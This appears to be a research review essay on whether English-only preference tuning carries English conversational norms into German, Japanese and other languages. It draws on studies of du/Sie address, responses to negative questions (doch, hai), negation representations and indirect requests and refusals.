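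A later study, *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), gives separate figures for German. It compared two versions of Llama 3 8B. One had only SFT on chat data that is almost entirely English, and the other also had DPO on an English preference dataset. GPT-4 judged their answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. DPO raised the win rate from 2.6% to 11.9% in German, a slightly smaller gain than in English, where it rose from about 6% to 17%. After a correction for length, the German win rate rose from 3.7% to 10.2%.

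The correction matters because the average reply across English, German, French, Spanish and Russian nearly doubled in length. Longer English replies alone could hardly explain that, since they would have had to become more than five times as long. So one conversational habit, answering at length, appears to carry over from English-only preference tuning to other languages. It would count as an import of English norms only if users of the other four languages want shorter replies than English speakers do, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

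They then used the tuned model's implicit reward to label German answers for another round of DPO. On 100 German pairs, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 67% of the time when the instruction was in English, but only 54% when it was in German, which is close to chance. When the answers were also translated into English, agreement fell to 46%. Training with German instructions in the scoring step barely improved the German win rate, while English instructions helped in every language. After two rounds with English instructions, the length-corrected German win rate reached 17.9%.

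This solution loses information about forms of address, because English has only one "you". When an English instruction replaces the German one, the scoring can't take into account whether the user wrote *du* or *Sie*, so it can't favour an answer that uses the same form.

Preference tuning on mostly English data has also done harm. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran DPO on three sizes of Tülu 2, a family of models based on Llama 2, and tested them on TyDiQA, in which a model reads a paragraph in one of nine languages (including English but not German or Japanese) and extracts the answer to a question. Scores fell by 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 13.5 for the 13-billion one and 17.8 for the 70-billion one, while win rates on open-ended English prompts rose by about 9 to 11 points. Ivison and colleagues' explanation is that DPO moves other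 languages further from anything the model saw in tuning.

Scoring may account for part of the loss. The score measures word overlap with a short correct answer, so every extra word lowers it, even when the reply contains the right answer. DPO lengthened the models' English replies by 15%, 37% and 40%, in the same order as the losses. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, scored TyDiQA with a classifier that tracks experts' judgements of whether an answer is right. By that measure, the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 did better than its Llama 2 base in most of the nine languages, although it had done worse by word overlap, 44.5 against 51.2. If length is the reason, part of the apparent loss of ability is the same habit of giving long answers, on a task that calls for two or three words.

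But scoring doesn't account for all of the harm. Under the more forgiving scoring, Zephyr, another chat model of the time, still declined significantly in six of nine languages. Ryan and colleagues attributed the difference between the two models to their SFT data. Zephyr's was 99.9% English. Tülu's developers had also meant to use English, but 13.1% of their data was in other languages, including 0.9% in German and 1.6% in Japanese. Only 71 of the more than one million examples were in Bengali, and Tülu got worse at Bengali. The two models differ in other respects too, so this explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't a controlled test. Still, claims that a model's training data is English-only should be checked against the data itself.

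Ryan and colleagues also found that one reward model's preference did not carry over to the chat model, even in English. The reward model used to train the chat model Starling ranks countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, with a rank correlation of 0.85 to a 2023 Gallup survey, but Starling kept its base model's ranking. This is probably because hardly any of the tuning prompts were about countries, so the reward model's ranking never affected training. A reward model's preference about *du* and *Sie* would likewise not affect training if all the tuning prompts were in English.

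### What the languages share inside the model

The best-documented case of English preference tuning changing replies in other languages concerns toxic language. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) ran DPO on about 24,600 English pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for the small multilingual model mGPT. Larger models improved less, but the share for Llama 3 8B still fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

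In mGPT, Li and colleagues traced the effect to 36 neurons out of almost 200,000. When active, each neuron makes a group of related words more likely in several languages. One of them promotes "propaganda", "corrupt", the German *Politiker* and the start of the Russian word for propaganda. English DPO made the neurons less active after toxic prompts in every language. When the researchers reduced the neurons' activity by hand, without any tuning, average toxicity fell from 0.175 to 0.032, so the neurons are a cause of the toxicity.

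The effect was largest in languages that mGPT represents similarly to English, such as German, and smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. The reduction tended to be larger in languages where the model's internal states better matched sentences with their translations (correlation 0.73). Tuning also made Aya 23's continuations less varied, with the proportion of distinct two-word sequences falling from 0.78 to 0.66, averaged over the 17 languages. This is consistent with a narrowing of style that spreads beyond English, but Li and colleagues didn't measure register or look separately at insults specific to one culture.

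An English preference can carry over when the other language uses the same internal features. Features for insults are candidates for sharing because every language has insults, and features for negation may be shared too. The German choice between *du* and *Sie* has no direct counterpart in English, but a model might still have shared features for "stranger" or "formal letter". English tuning could strengthen these without changing how the model uses them to choose a German pronoun.

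Researchers disagree about how English the shared part is. With a technique called the logit lens, they can work out which word a model would produce if a given layer were its last. Chris Wendler and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), using tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese. In the middle layers, the English word for the answer was more probable than the Chinese one, and this reversed only near the last layer. They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, and they don't conclude that the model thinks in English.

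In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar examined whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin and found that words with a lot of meaning often appeared first in a near-English form. They also steered models by adding a direction to the models' internal states. Directions computed from English text worked better than those computed from the language the model was writing. They concluded that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the input and output languages.

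Other results suggest that models' internal representations are less English. Chengzhi Zhong and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to study how models process Japanese. Llama 2 used English as an intermediate step, but a version with further Japanese pretraining and a model trained on balanced English and Japanese data used both languages internally. Clément Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) averaged a concept's internal representation over several languages and inserted the average into a translation task. This improved the model's translations, which is hard to explain if the model represents the concept as an English word. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found a shared core with separate parts for each language. English still had an advantage as the default output language.

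The results agree more than the titles suggest. Models share many internal representations across languages, and these lean towards the language that dominated pretraining, though less so in models with more balanced data. English training could therefore improve conversational ability in other languages, import English norms into them, or both. If the shared representation describes the situation ("a favour from a stranger"), English training can improve it, and the German-specific part of the model can still supply *könnten Sie bitte*. If it already contains something like "would you mind", the German reply may be a stiff, literal translation. The logit lens can't distinguish these cases because it shows single words, not the plan for a request.

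One finding suggests that German-specific norms may survive English preference training. Hong and colleagues compared how their reward models represented the same passage in five languages. After English training, the representations stayed closest to those of the original model, while Korean training made the five languages' representations most similar to each other. English preference training may disturb less of what a model has learned about other languages. That would help preserve German norms, but it wouldn't make the model better at applying them.

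### What a win rate can miss

A higher win rate in German is only weak evidence that a model follows German conversational norms better, because the tests are unlikely to detect such an improvement. The improvement is still plausible, since a model that picks up more of the prompt should also pick up who will read the reply.

The first obstacle to learning about conversational norms from these studies is their prompts. Yang and colleagues, Dang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all trained on prompts machine-translated from English, so the choice between *du* and *Sie* in German prompts came from a translation system rather than a user. Dang and colleagues' main test set was designed to avoid instructions with cultural or geographic references. This makes the comparison across 23 languages fairer, but it removes much of what a test of norms would need. Zhang and colleagues' open-ended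 test covers coding, mathematics and creative writing, and a request for a Python function, for example, gives little indication of how formal the reply should be.

Translated reward benchmarks have a related flaw. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues used picks the right answer 88% of the time on M-RewardBench, which covers 23 languages. But in a translated benchmark, the right answer is the translation of whichever answer was better in English. If the translation system uses *Sie* in both answers, the pair can't test pronoun choice. If it uses *du* in the better answer and *Sie* in the worse one, a reward model that prefers the worse answer because of its pronoun is marked wrong.

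Wu and colleagues found that the model judges GPT-4 and PaLM 2 agreed with people about 60% to 70% of the time, roughly as often as people agree with each other. This is reassuring about overall quality, but small errors could easily go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues' two judges disagreed on whether the tuned Aya model had improved in Danish, with one giving it a win rate of 61.0% and the other 49.3%, and there was no human evaluation to settle it. A judge that mainly rewards helpful, complete answers may overlook a *du* that a German customer would find too familiar.

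In English, the two measures have already moved in opposite directions. The DPO step that made OLMo-2-7B better at explaining what speakers intend also made it match a user's informal register less. If a model can improve by a judge's standards while adapting less to its users in the language of its training data, the same could be happening in German even when its win rate rises.

A researcher with a set of judged German replies could easily check whether the form of address affects the judge's verdicts. They would change *Sie* to *du* in half of the replies to formal prompts, correct the verbs and have the same judge compare the replies again. If the win rate barely changes, the judge's verdicts don't depend on the form of address, and the earlier ones provide no evidence about it.

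## Does the handling of negation carry over?

Every language has a way to deny a statement, so English training might help a model with negation more than with the choice between *du* and *Sie*, the informal and formal German words for "you". But the conversational uses of negation differ between languages. A German speaker who is asked *Kommst du nicht mit?* ("aren't you coming along?") and is coming says *doch*, a word with no English equivalent. Japanese speakers often phrase polite requests as negative questions. Recent models mostly keep the meaning of a negated sentence when they translate it, but they are much less consistent when they answer a negative question with "yes" or "no".

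### Turning "not" on and off

Older models had trouble with negation even in English. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that models including GPT-3 and InstructGPT often failed to detect negation.

Newer models translate negated sentences almost without error. To find out how, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied six open, post-trained models in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*: three sizes of Gemma 3, two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. The main languages were English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese.

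The method starts with pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "He is happy with the price" and "He is not happy with the price". As a model reads a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word at each layer. For 150 pairs in one language, the researchers subtracted the activations of the positive sentence from those of the negative one and averaged the differences:

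d = average of (h_neg − h_pos)

Here h_neg and h_pos are the activations at the same layer and position in the two sentences, for example at the verb. Whatever the sentences say about prices largely cancels out, and d is left as a direction that stands mainly for negation. When the model translates a new sentence, the researchers change its activations for that sentence:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α should add a negation and a negative α should remove one. Suppose d comes from English pairs and the model has to translate *Le public applaudit l'orchestre* ("the audience applauds the orchestra") into English. The intervention succeeds if the translation becomes "the audience does not applaud the orchestra" and nothing else about its content changes.

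Across the six models and four languages, the English direction added a negation in 48% to 100% of test sentences and removed one in 77% to 99%. In the three models where it worked best (the two larger Gemmas and Qwen3.5 9B), it added one in at least 93% of French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences. Random directions of the same size typically added no negations and removed at most 8%, so a general disturbance can't explain the effect. In three of the models, the English direction also worked in at least 85% of Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian sentences, although none of these languages was used to choose it.

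This is strong evidence of a shared representation, which could let English training affect other languages. But it covers only translation, and it doesn't include German or Japanese. In the pairs used to find the directions, a separate word such as *not* or *pas* carried the negation, whereas Japanese usually puts it in the verb ending (*ikimasu*, "I go", and *ikimasen*, "I don't go"). Such differences can matter even within English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix (as in "unlikely") or as "not". Still, the direction isn't tied entirely to a separate word for "not". Nguyen and colleagues found 44 cases where a model had translated a Chinese negative with a word like "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them.

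Yoshida, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *否定理解能力を評価するための日本語言語推論データセットの構築* ("Building a Japanese inference dataset to evaluate the understanding of negation"), added *nai* or *zu*, two forms of "not", to existing Japanese sentence pairs. They avoided translated sentences because these can sound unnatural in Japanese. A model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The best of four small instruction-tuned models, LLM-jp-3 13B, got 78% of the original pairs right and 66% of the negated ones. But negation didn't lower accuracy for every model. Swallow 8B, a Japanese model built on Llama 3.1, got 41% of the original pairs right and 55% of the negated ones. The study didn't test base versions of the four models.

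### Why image-text models do worse

*Disparities in Negation Understanding Across Languages in Vision-Language Models* (Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues. It tested three models that match captions to pictures, in seven languages. The models had to choose among four captions for a picture, some of them negated, so guessing would get 25% right. CLIP, which learned mostly from English captions, scored 39% in English, 18% in Greek and 12% in Tagalog. MultiCLIP, a multilingual version, had much more even scores across languages but averaged only 41%.

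CLIP turns the caption and the picture each into a list of numbers, then measures how similar the two lists are. Unlike a chat assistant, it never has to continue a text in which a "not" changes what comes next, and people seldom write captions about what a picture doesn't show. A caption that says "there is no boat" can therefore match a picture of a boat because it mentions one. CLIP's low Greek score also reflects how little Greek it learned. We can infer little from this about a chat assistant, which has been trained on negated sentences in many languages.

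SpaceVLM, a correction that splits a caption into what it affirms and what it denies, raised MultiCLIP's English score from 41% to 66% but lowered its Russian score from 43% to 36%. The correction used a threshold set on English data. An improvement designed around English sentences can therefore fail in another language, even one the model initially handles equally well.

### *Doch*, *hai* and the negative request

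Linguists traditionally distinguish two ways of answering a negative question. In a polarity-based system, "yes" goes with a positive statement and "no" with a negative one. In a truth-based system, "yes" means that the negative statement is right. English is the usual textbook example of the first system, and Japanese of the second.

Besides *ja* and *nein*, German has a third response word, *doch*. Asked *Raucht Bill nicht?* ("does Bill not smoke?"), a German can say *doch* to mean that he does. *Response Particles* (2017), a talk by the linguist Berry Claus and colleagues, reports that both *nein* and *ja* can mean that he doesn't. *Puzzling response particles* (Claus, Meijer and colleagues, 2017) tested replies to negative statements rather than questions, and found that most speakers preferred *ja* for agreeing, while some preferred *nein*. So only *doch* gives a clear test of a German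 assistant. If the assistant answered a neutral negative question with *ja, er raucht* ("yes, he smokes") instead of *doch*, that would look like English "yes, he does" in German words.

In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") or the casual *un* can confirm that something is not the case. SoraNews24's *When yes means no* (2016) describes someone who hears that the milk has run out and asks *Gyūnyū nai tte?* ("we don't have any milk?"). The reply *un* means there is none, whereas an English speaker would normally say "no".

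But *hai* does not always confirm the negative. *Issho ni ikimasen ka?* ("won't you come along?") is an invitation, and *hai* accepts it. This also happens outside invitations. Inoue (1994), in *On the so-called "unanalytic negative questions" in Japanese*, distinguishes plain negative questions from leading ones. *Zenzen samuku nai ka?* ("is it not cold at all?") asks whether the negative is true. In *sukoshi samuku nai ka?* ("isn't it a bit cold?"), the negative ending suggests that it is cold, so *hai* would normally mean that it is. On a train, the second question could also be an indirect request to close the window.

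Open requests work similarly. *Mado o shimete kuremasen ka?* literally means "won't you give me the closing of the window?", and *hai* means "yes, I'll close it". As with *itadakemasen ka*, the negative form is more polite than the positive one (*shimete kuremasu ka*). English "won't you close the window?" can sound impatient, and so can German *Können Sie nicht das Fenster zumachen?* ("can't you close the window?"). A model that followed English habits might therefore avoid negative questions in Japanese requests where a Japanese writer would use them. A model that had learned "*hai* confirms the negative" as a fixed rule would mistake an acceptance for a refusal.

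### What assistants do with negative questions

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. They gave eight recent assistants, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, short stories about moral choices and asked for a verdict in six languages. In one condition, the assistant had to begin its sentence with "yes" or "no", or the local equivalents, which in German included *doch*. Another model then read the whole sentence to determine the assistant's actual verdict. Native readers checked samples of these readings and agreed with 96 out of 100 in German and 97 out of 100 in Japanese.

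The table shows how often the first word followed the polarity-based pattern, averaged over the eight assistants. For "Do you not oppose it?", the polarity-based answers are "yes, I oppose it" and "no, I don't oppose it". Each row combines several similar questions.

| Type of question | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 99% | 97% | 80% |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 97% | 58% | no matching question |
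| "Do you not oppose it?" | 22% | 59% | 42% |

The assistants don't simply use English answering habits everywhere. If they did, the German and Japanese figures would be close to the English ones, but in the second row German is nearly 40 points lower. Surprisingly, in the third row the assistants' English answers usually followed the supposedly Japanese pattern, as in "yes, I don't oppose it". The assistants therefore have no single English habit to carry over, and a *hai* that confirms the negative in reply to such a question can't show whether a model has learned the Japanese norm.

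It's also hard to say which German and Japanese figures are right, because Huang and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions. Japanese speakers might well use *hai* differently after "don't you think it was wrong?", which suggests that the speaker thinks it was, than after a more neutral question. In German, *ja* and *nein* can both agree with a negative, but the scoring counted one as following the polarity-based pattern and the other as breaking it. The scoring also treated *doch* as a kind of *ja*, so an assistant could score 100% without ever using *doch*. The stories didn't call for invitations or requests, so the figures don't cover those.

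The study does show that an assistant can understand a negative question and still begin its reply with a "yes" or "no" that doesn't follow the polarity-based rule. When assistants answered in a free sentence, their verdicts on the stories were nearly the same whether the question was positive or negative (the typical correlation was 0.94). But when they had to begin with "yes" or "no", reading only that first word by the rule gave the wrong verdict in 31% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3% for positive ones. The assistants understood the negation well enough to judge the stories consistently, but their choice of "yes" or "no" still depended on the wording, the language and the model.

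An older report describes behavior that looks more like an import from English. In *Japanese yes and no*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that GPT-4o was answering Japanese negative questions in the English way. The user tested a set of such questions and reported accuracies of 29% for a version of GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4o mini, where guessing would give about 50%. Scores this far below chance mean the models were following the wrong rule. The user suspected reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference tuning. This is possible, but a single run on finished assistants can't separate its effects from those of pretraining.

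### "Do not" as an instruction

Users also negate when they tell an assistant what to avoid. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines requests such as asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". In Qwen2.5 7B, a post-trained model, the instruction made the forbidden word less likely when the model complied, but had much less effect or none when it failed. More recent models seem to do better. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models generally complied when asked to describe a word without using certain other words, as in the party game Taboo, though compliance dropped to 72% in a test with reasoning switched off.

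There appears to be no German or Japanese counterpart to these tests. One would be easy to build, but it would mostly measure ability, because a user who forbids a word wants the same thing in any language. The norms matter more when the assistant has to write the prohibition itself. A model that follows every negative instruction in Japanese could still write notices that sound translated. Japanese notices often use *go-enryo kudasai* ("please refrain"), which contains no negation, while a literal translation of "Please do not smoke", *tabako o suwanaide kudasai*, is correct but blunter.

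### Before or after post-training?

A model must handle the meaning of negation well to handle its uses well, since a model that overlooks the *nicht* in a question has no basis for answering *doch*. But handling the meaning well isn't enough, as the 31% of misleading first words shows. Nguyen and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether a model answers or asks negative questions as Germans or Japanese people do.

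Much of the models' ability to handle the meaning of negation probably comes from pretraining. Nguyen and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of separate features, to look for a single feature that controls negation. For Qwen3.5 9B, the available features came from the base model. One of them, applied to the post-trained model, added or removed negation in at least 93% of sentences in each of the four main languages. Llama's base-model feature also worked, though less well in Vietnamese. The researchers didn't intervene on the base models themselves, but a feature learned from a base model can hardly come from later training.

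Post-training may still teach a model to act on a negation it already represents. Summarising the 2023 results, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* notes that larger models were no better, or even worse, at noticing negation, and only instruction tuning reduced the problem. Those results cover only English.

There is even less evidence about conversational use, because Huang and colleagues tested only finished assistants. Even assistants from one company differed. When asked *hantai shinai n desu ka* ("do you not oppose it?"), Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 leaned towards the polarity-based pattern, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the truth-based one. If English post-training pushes models towards one convention, it doesn't do so reliably.

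Negative questions would suit a before-and-after comparison unusually well, because a base model can be tested on them without having to hold a conversation. A researcher can give each version of the model a short written dialogue with a neutral question, *Ikanai n desu ka?* ("are you not going?"), and compare the probabilities of *hai, ikimasen* ("yes, I'm not going") and *iie, ikimasen* ("no, I'm not going"). A shift towards *iie* after English-only tuning would suggest that the model had carried over the usual English answer. In German, the sign would be a shift from *doch* to *ja* before "I am coming". The test should also include invitations, because otherwise a model that had only become more likely to say *hai* in general would seem to have learned the Japanese norm.

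## Are indirect requests and refusals understood outside English?

Someone who takes "it's cold in here" only as a remark about the temperature misses the request. The best current models usually avoid this mistake in English and do almost as well in Chinese and Korean. Smaller models take hints literally more often, and some do much worse outside English. The German results date from 2024, and the correct interpretation of some Japanese refusals is unclear.

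### From commands to hints

In the 1980s, linguists from several countries compared how people make requests in the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project (CCSARP). They gave students written dialogues with a line missing, in which, for example, someone asks a roommate to clean the kitchen. They then sorted the requests that the students wrote by directness. Kim and colleagues use the project's scale in their English and Korean test, with these examples:

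| Level | Example | What the listener has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Open the window." | Nothing beyond understanding the words |
| Conventionally indirect | "Can you open the window?" | Recognise a standard way of asking |
| Non-conventionally indirect, strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | Make one inference |
| Non-conventionally indirect, mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | Make two or more inferences |

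In the original scheme, the direct level also includes "you should open the window" and "I'd like you to open the window", because the wording makes the speaker's wish plain.

Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Juliane House reported in 1989 that conventionally indirect requests were the most common type in all five languages they examined. Speakers of Australian English were the least direct and speakers of Argentinian Spanish the most direct, with Germans in between. People were also more direct when they played a police officer telling a driver to move a car than when they asked a neighbour for a lift.

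An assistant that brought English habits into German should therefore make fewer direct requests than Germans do. Testing this would take new data from German speakers, since the project's data came from students in the 1980s. The project also compared German with Australian English, whereas the English in post-training data is mostly American.

### Older models and the literal reading

Many tests of implied meaning build on the philosopher Paul Grice. In 1975 he argued that listeners expect speakers to cooperate by following four maxims: say as much as is needed (quantity), be truthful (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). When a reply seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative.

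Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 300 multiple-choice items in Korean for *MultiPragEval*, 60 for each of Grice's four maxims and 60 in which the literal meaning is correct. They translated the items into English, German and Chinese with DeepL. Korean linguists with advanced knowledge of each language then revised the translations and adapted names and settings, and native speakers checked the results. In one English item, a visitor asks why there are so many oranges in the kitchen, and the host says, "My uncle lives in Florida." In the German version, the host has a lot of wine and an uncle who runs a vineyard in Freiburg. The right answer is that the oranges or wine came from the uncle.

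The scores below are percentages of correct answers on the four maxims.

| | English | German | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0 | 82.8 | 87.1 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 81.3 | 68.8 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 40.0 | 32.5 | 46.8 |

These models are no longer current, and there seem to be no comparable German results for newer ones. In 2024, the two best models were already only two or three points worse in German than in English.

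The three strongest models in the table did best in Korean, not English. Park and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen an earlier Korean version of the test in training, or that some of the meaning may have been lost in translation. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, found support for the second explanation when they translated the English items into Slovene. Some of the English read like a translation from Korean, and the two researchers had to consult the other language versions to work out what a speaker meant. Some poor English items may therefore have made the English scores too low.

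The earlier Korean version, presented in *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024), had 120 items. GPT-3.5 chose the literal reading 54% of the time and the intended one 40%. Human graders gave it 61 points out of 100 when it had to explain the meaning in its own words. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-3.5 seems to have understood more than its choices suggested, and the literal option may have drawn it away from the right answer.

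In a later study, *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the same research group tested language models' understanding of indirect speech acts with 120 pairs of items. Each pair uses one sentence in two contexts. For example, "It's nice outside" answers a spouse's question about the weather in one context. In the other, a wife says it to a husband who has been lying on the sofa all day, to suggest going out. The researchers also gave the test to 52 Koreans in their twenties who had not studied linguistics. The last column of the table covers the indirect items that ask or suggest that the listener do something.

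| | Direct items | All indirect items | Indirect requests and suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.2% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2% | 74.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 58.1% | 38.3% |
| Solar 10.7B | 84.4% | 45.6% | 32.5% |

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 both scored about 72% overall, against 78% for people, but their results on direct and indirect items differed. GPT-4 beat people on the direct items and fell far behind them on the indirect ones, which is consistent with favouring the literal reading regardless of context. The other ten models also did worse on the indirect items, and the average gap across all models except Claude 3 Opus was 32 points. Poor Korean would not explain the gap, because the direct and indirect items use the same sentences.

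The answer key isn't always a reliable guide to Korean norms. In one item, a restaurant employee tells people in a queue, "It's sold out." The key classes this as a suggestion to go elsewhere, but all 52 people and all 12 models took it as information. Since the models gave the same answer as every native speaker, it is hardly a mistake. The key works better for an item in which a speaker points at an air conditioner and says, "It's too cold," which 51 of the people and 10 of the models recognised as a request.

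### Newer models

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models in English and Mandarin Chinese, with built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The part on indirect speech has 20 short stories in each language. Language models adapted the English stories for Chinese readers, and people chose the best versions and corrected them. Five of the eight models scored as follows.

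| Indirect speech | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.3% | 36.7% |

One story is worth five points, so small differences mean little. But the drop for the Llama models also appears in the full test, which adds irony, humour and other kinds of implied meaning. The three Llama models averaged 13 points lower in Chinese than in English, while Gemini scored less than one point lower and the four Chinese models about three points higher. Cao and colleagues suggest that pretraining could be responsible, since Llama 3 was trained on little non-English text. They present this only as a possibility because the model families differ in many other ways.

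In both languages, more than 84% of the models' errors on indirect speech were literal readings. On ironic lines from a Chinese sitcom, 76% of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15% of the errors that ten native speakers made. Prompting the models to reason step by step slightly raised the literal share of their errors, as Park and colleagues had already found in Korean. Prompting them to think about the speaker's state of mind lowered that share.

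The test by Kim and colleagues adds a picture to each remark, so that the model can see who is speaking to whom and where. GPT-5.2 got 82% right in English and 78% in Korean, and Gemini 3 got 93% and 88%. Averaged over all eight models, including much weaker ones, accuracy depended on the level of directness:

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Conventionally indirect | 80% | 77% |
| Strong hint | 85% | 58% |
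| Mild hint | 45% | 50% |

Listeners have to learn conventional indirect forms separately for each language, but the models handled them about equally well in English and Korean, probably because these forms are common in ordinary text. The models had more trouble with strong hints in Korean, where some errors came from gaps in knowledge about Korean food or generational differences.

Native speakers wrote the Korean items and checked the English ones, which came from English-language research. This avoids translation problems, but the Korean strong hints may simply be harder than the English ones, and Kim and colleagues report no human scores that would show whether they are. The set is also small, with 57 Korean and 45 English items, and the pictures matter less than intended. When the researchers shuffled them, GPT-5.2 still got 73% right in English and 65% in Korean.

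GPT-5 also did well in Slovene, a smaller language, scoring 81% on the Slovene version of MultiPragEval, compared with about 85% for people. Brglez and Vintar warn, however, that the Slovene items are still so similar to the English ones that a model might solve them by relying on English.

### A refusal that sounds like a promise

Japanese speakers often decline without saying no. They can turn down an invitation by saying *chotto...* ("it's a bit...") and letting the sentence trail off. *Kentō shimasu* ("we will consider it") may be sincere or may be a polite refusal, and adding *mae-muki ni* ("positively") doesn't make clear which. English speakers do something similar with "we'll bear it in mind", so the languages differ in which phrases count as refusals and how often people use them.

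*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 253 exchanges between investors and Japanese companies that accompany *Ebisu* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese finance. The models graded each company's reply from −2, a strong refusal, to +2, a strong commitment. Always answering "weak commitment" would match the annotators' grade 55% of the time. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched it 62% of the time, GPT-5.4 56%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 55% and Qwen3 235B 54%.

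The annotators' grades are open to dispute, so this apparent failure to understand Japanese may not be one. In one exchange, which Chang and colleagues paraphrase, an investor asks whether the company would consider a higher dividend, and the company answers that it takes the point seriously and "will consider it positively". The annotators graded this as a weak commitment, although the same words can be a polite way of promising nothing. When the researchers told the models to prefer the practical meaning over the literal one, the models changed their grade for 28% of the replies that annotators had called weak commitments, mostly to neutral. Shortening the instructions changed about as many grades overall, so the changes can't all be attributed to the distinction between literal and practical meaning.

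A model that reads "will consider it positively" as a mild yes could be taking the words literally, reading them as an English speaker would, or reading them as the Japanese annotators did, and the score doesn't show which. The data also contains only 13 replies that the annotators graded as refusals, too few to show whether models recognise them. More exposure to Japanese doesn't seem to be enough, since *Ebisu* reports that further pretraining on Japanese financial text did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

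J-PragEval, from *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026), attempts to test refusals more directly. It has 56 items for each of four features of Japanese: honorifics, dropped subjects, verbs that depend on whose side the speaker takes, and indirect refusals. Each item has two scenarios and two possible continuations. A model that distinguishes the scenarios should prefer one continuation in the first and the other in the second.

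The paper reports results only for TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model. The model's preference changed with the scenario 43% of the time on refusal items, which is roughly chance, compared with 93% on honorifics. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, distinguished the two refusal scenarios with 95% accuracy.

Braun attributes this mismatch to the items. The paired scenarios differ in more than the need for tact, so the probe can succeed without detecting anything about refusals. The indirect refusals are also longer than the direct ones, and a model gives longer text a lower total probability. Braun corrected for length. However, the paper's accuracy figures for these items, 0% and 2%, are incompatible with a 43% rate of change and probably lack the correction. Braun plans to redesign the items, have independent native speakers annotate them and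 add English counterparts. Until then, J-PragEval provides no evidence about whether models understand Japanese refusals.

### Can parallel items reveal different norms?

Researchers write parallel test items so that the right answer is the same in every language. They adapt whatever doesn't carry over and drop what they can't adapt. Cao and colleagues, for instance, left out five English jokes because the puns had no Chinese equivalent. These changes make the scores easier to compare, but they tend to remove remarks that English and Chinese listeners would understand differently. Those are the remarks that could show whether a model follows English norms in Chinese.

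The models' most common mistake is taking remarks literally. This points to a lack of ability rather than imported English norms, because an English speaker on the sofa would also hear a suggestion in "it's nice outside". A high score in German wouldn't rule out imported norms, since the German and English answers to these items are the same.

To detect an imported norm, researchers would have to give speakers of each language the same situation and collect their answers, as the CCSARP did for requests. For example, they could ask Japanese and American readers how likely a company is to raise its dividend after saying it "will consider it positively". If the Japanese readers said 20% and the Americans 50%, a model's estimate of 45% when asked in Japanese would be closer to the American reading. Asking the model the same question before and after English-only tuning would show whether the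 tuning had moved its estimate toward that reading.

### Understanding a request and making one

None of these tests measures how well a model writes requests, which an assistant also has to do. A hint usually has one intended meaning, but a speaker who wants the window closed can choose among many acceptable wordings, and norms matter most in that choice. A model could understand every German hint and still suggest that a user ask a friend the stiff *Würde es dir etwas ausmachen, das Fenster zu schließen?* In Japanese, it might leave out the negative questions that make requests more polite.

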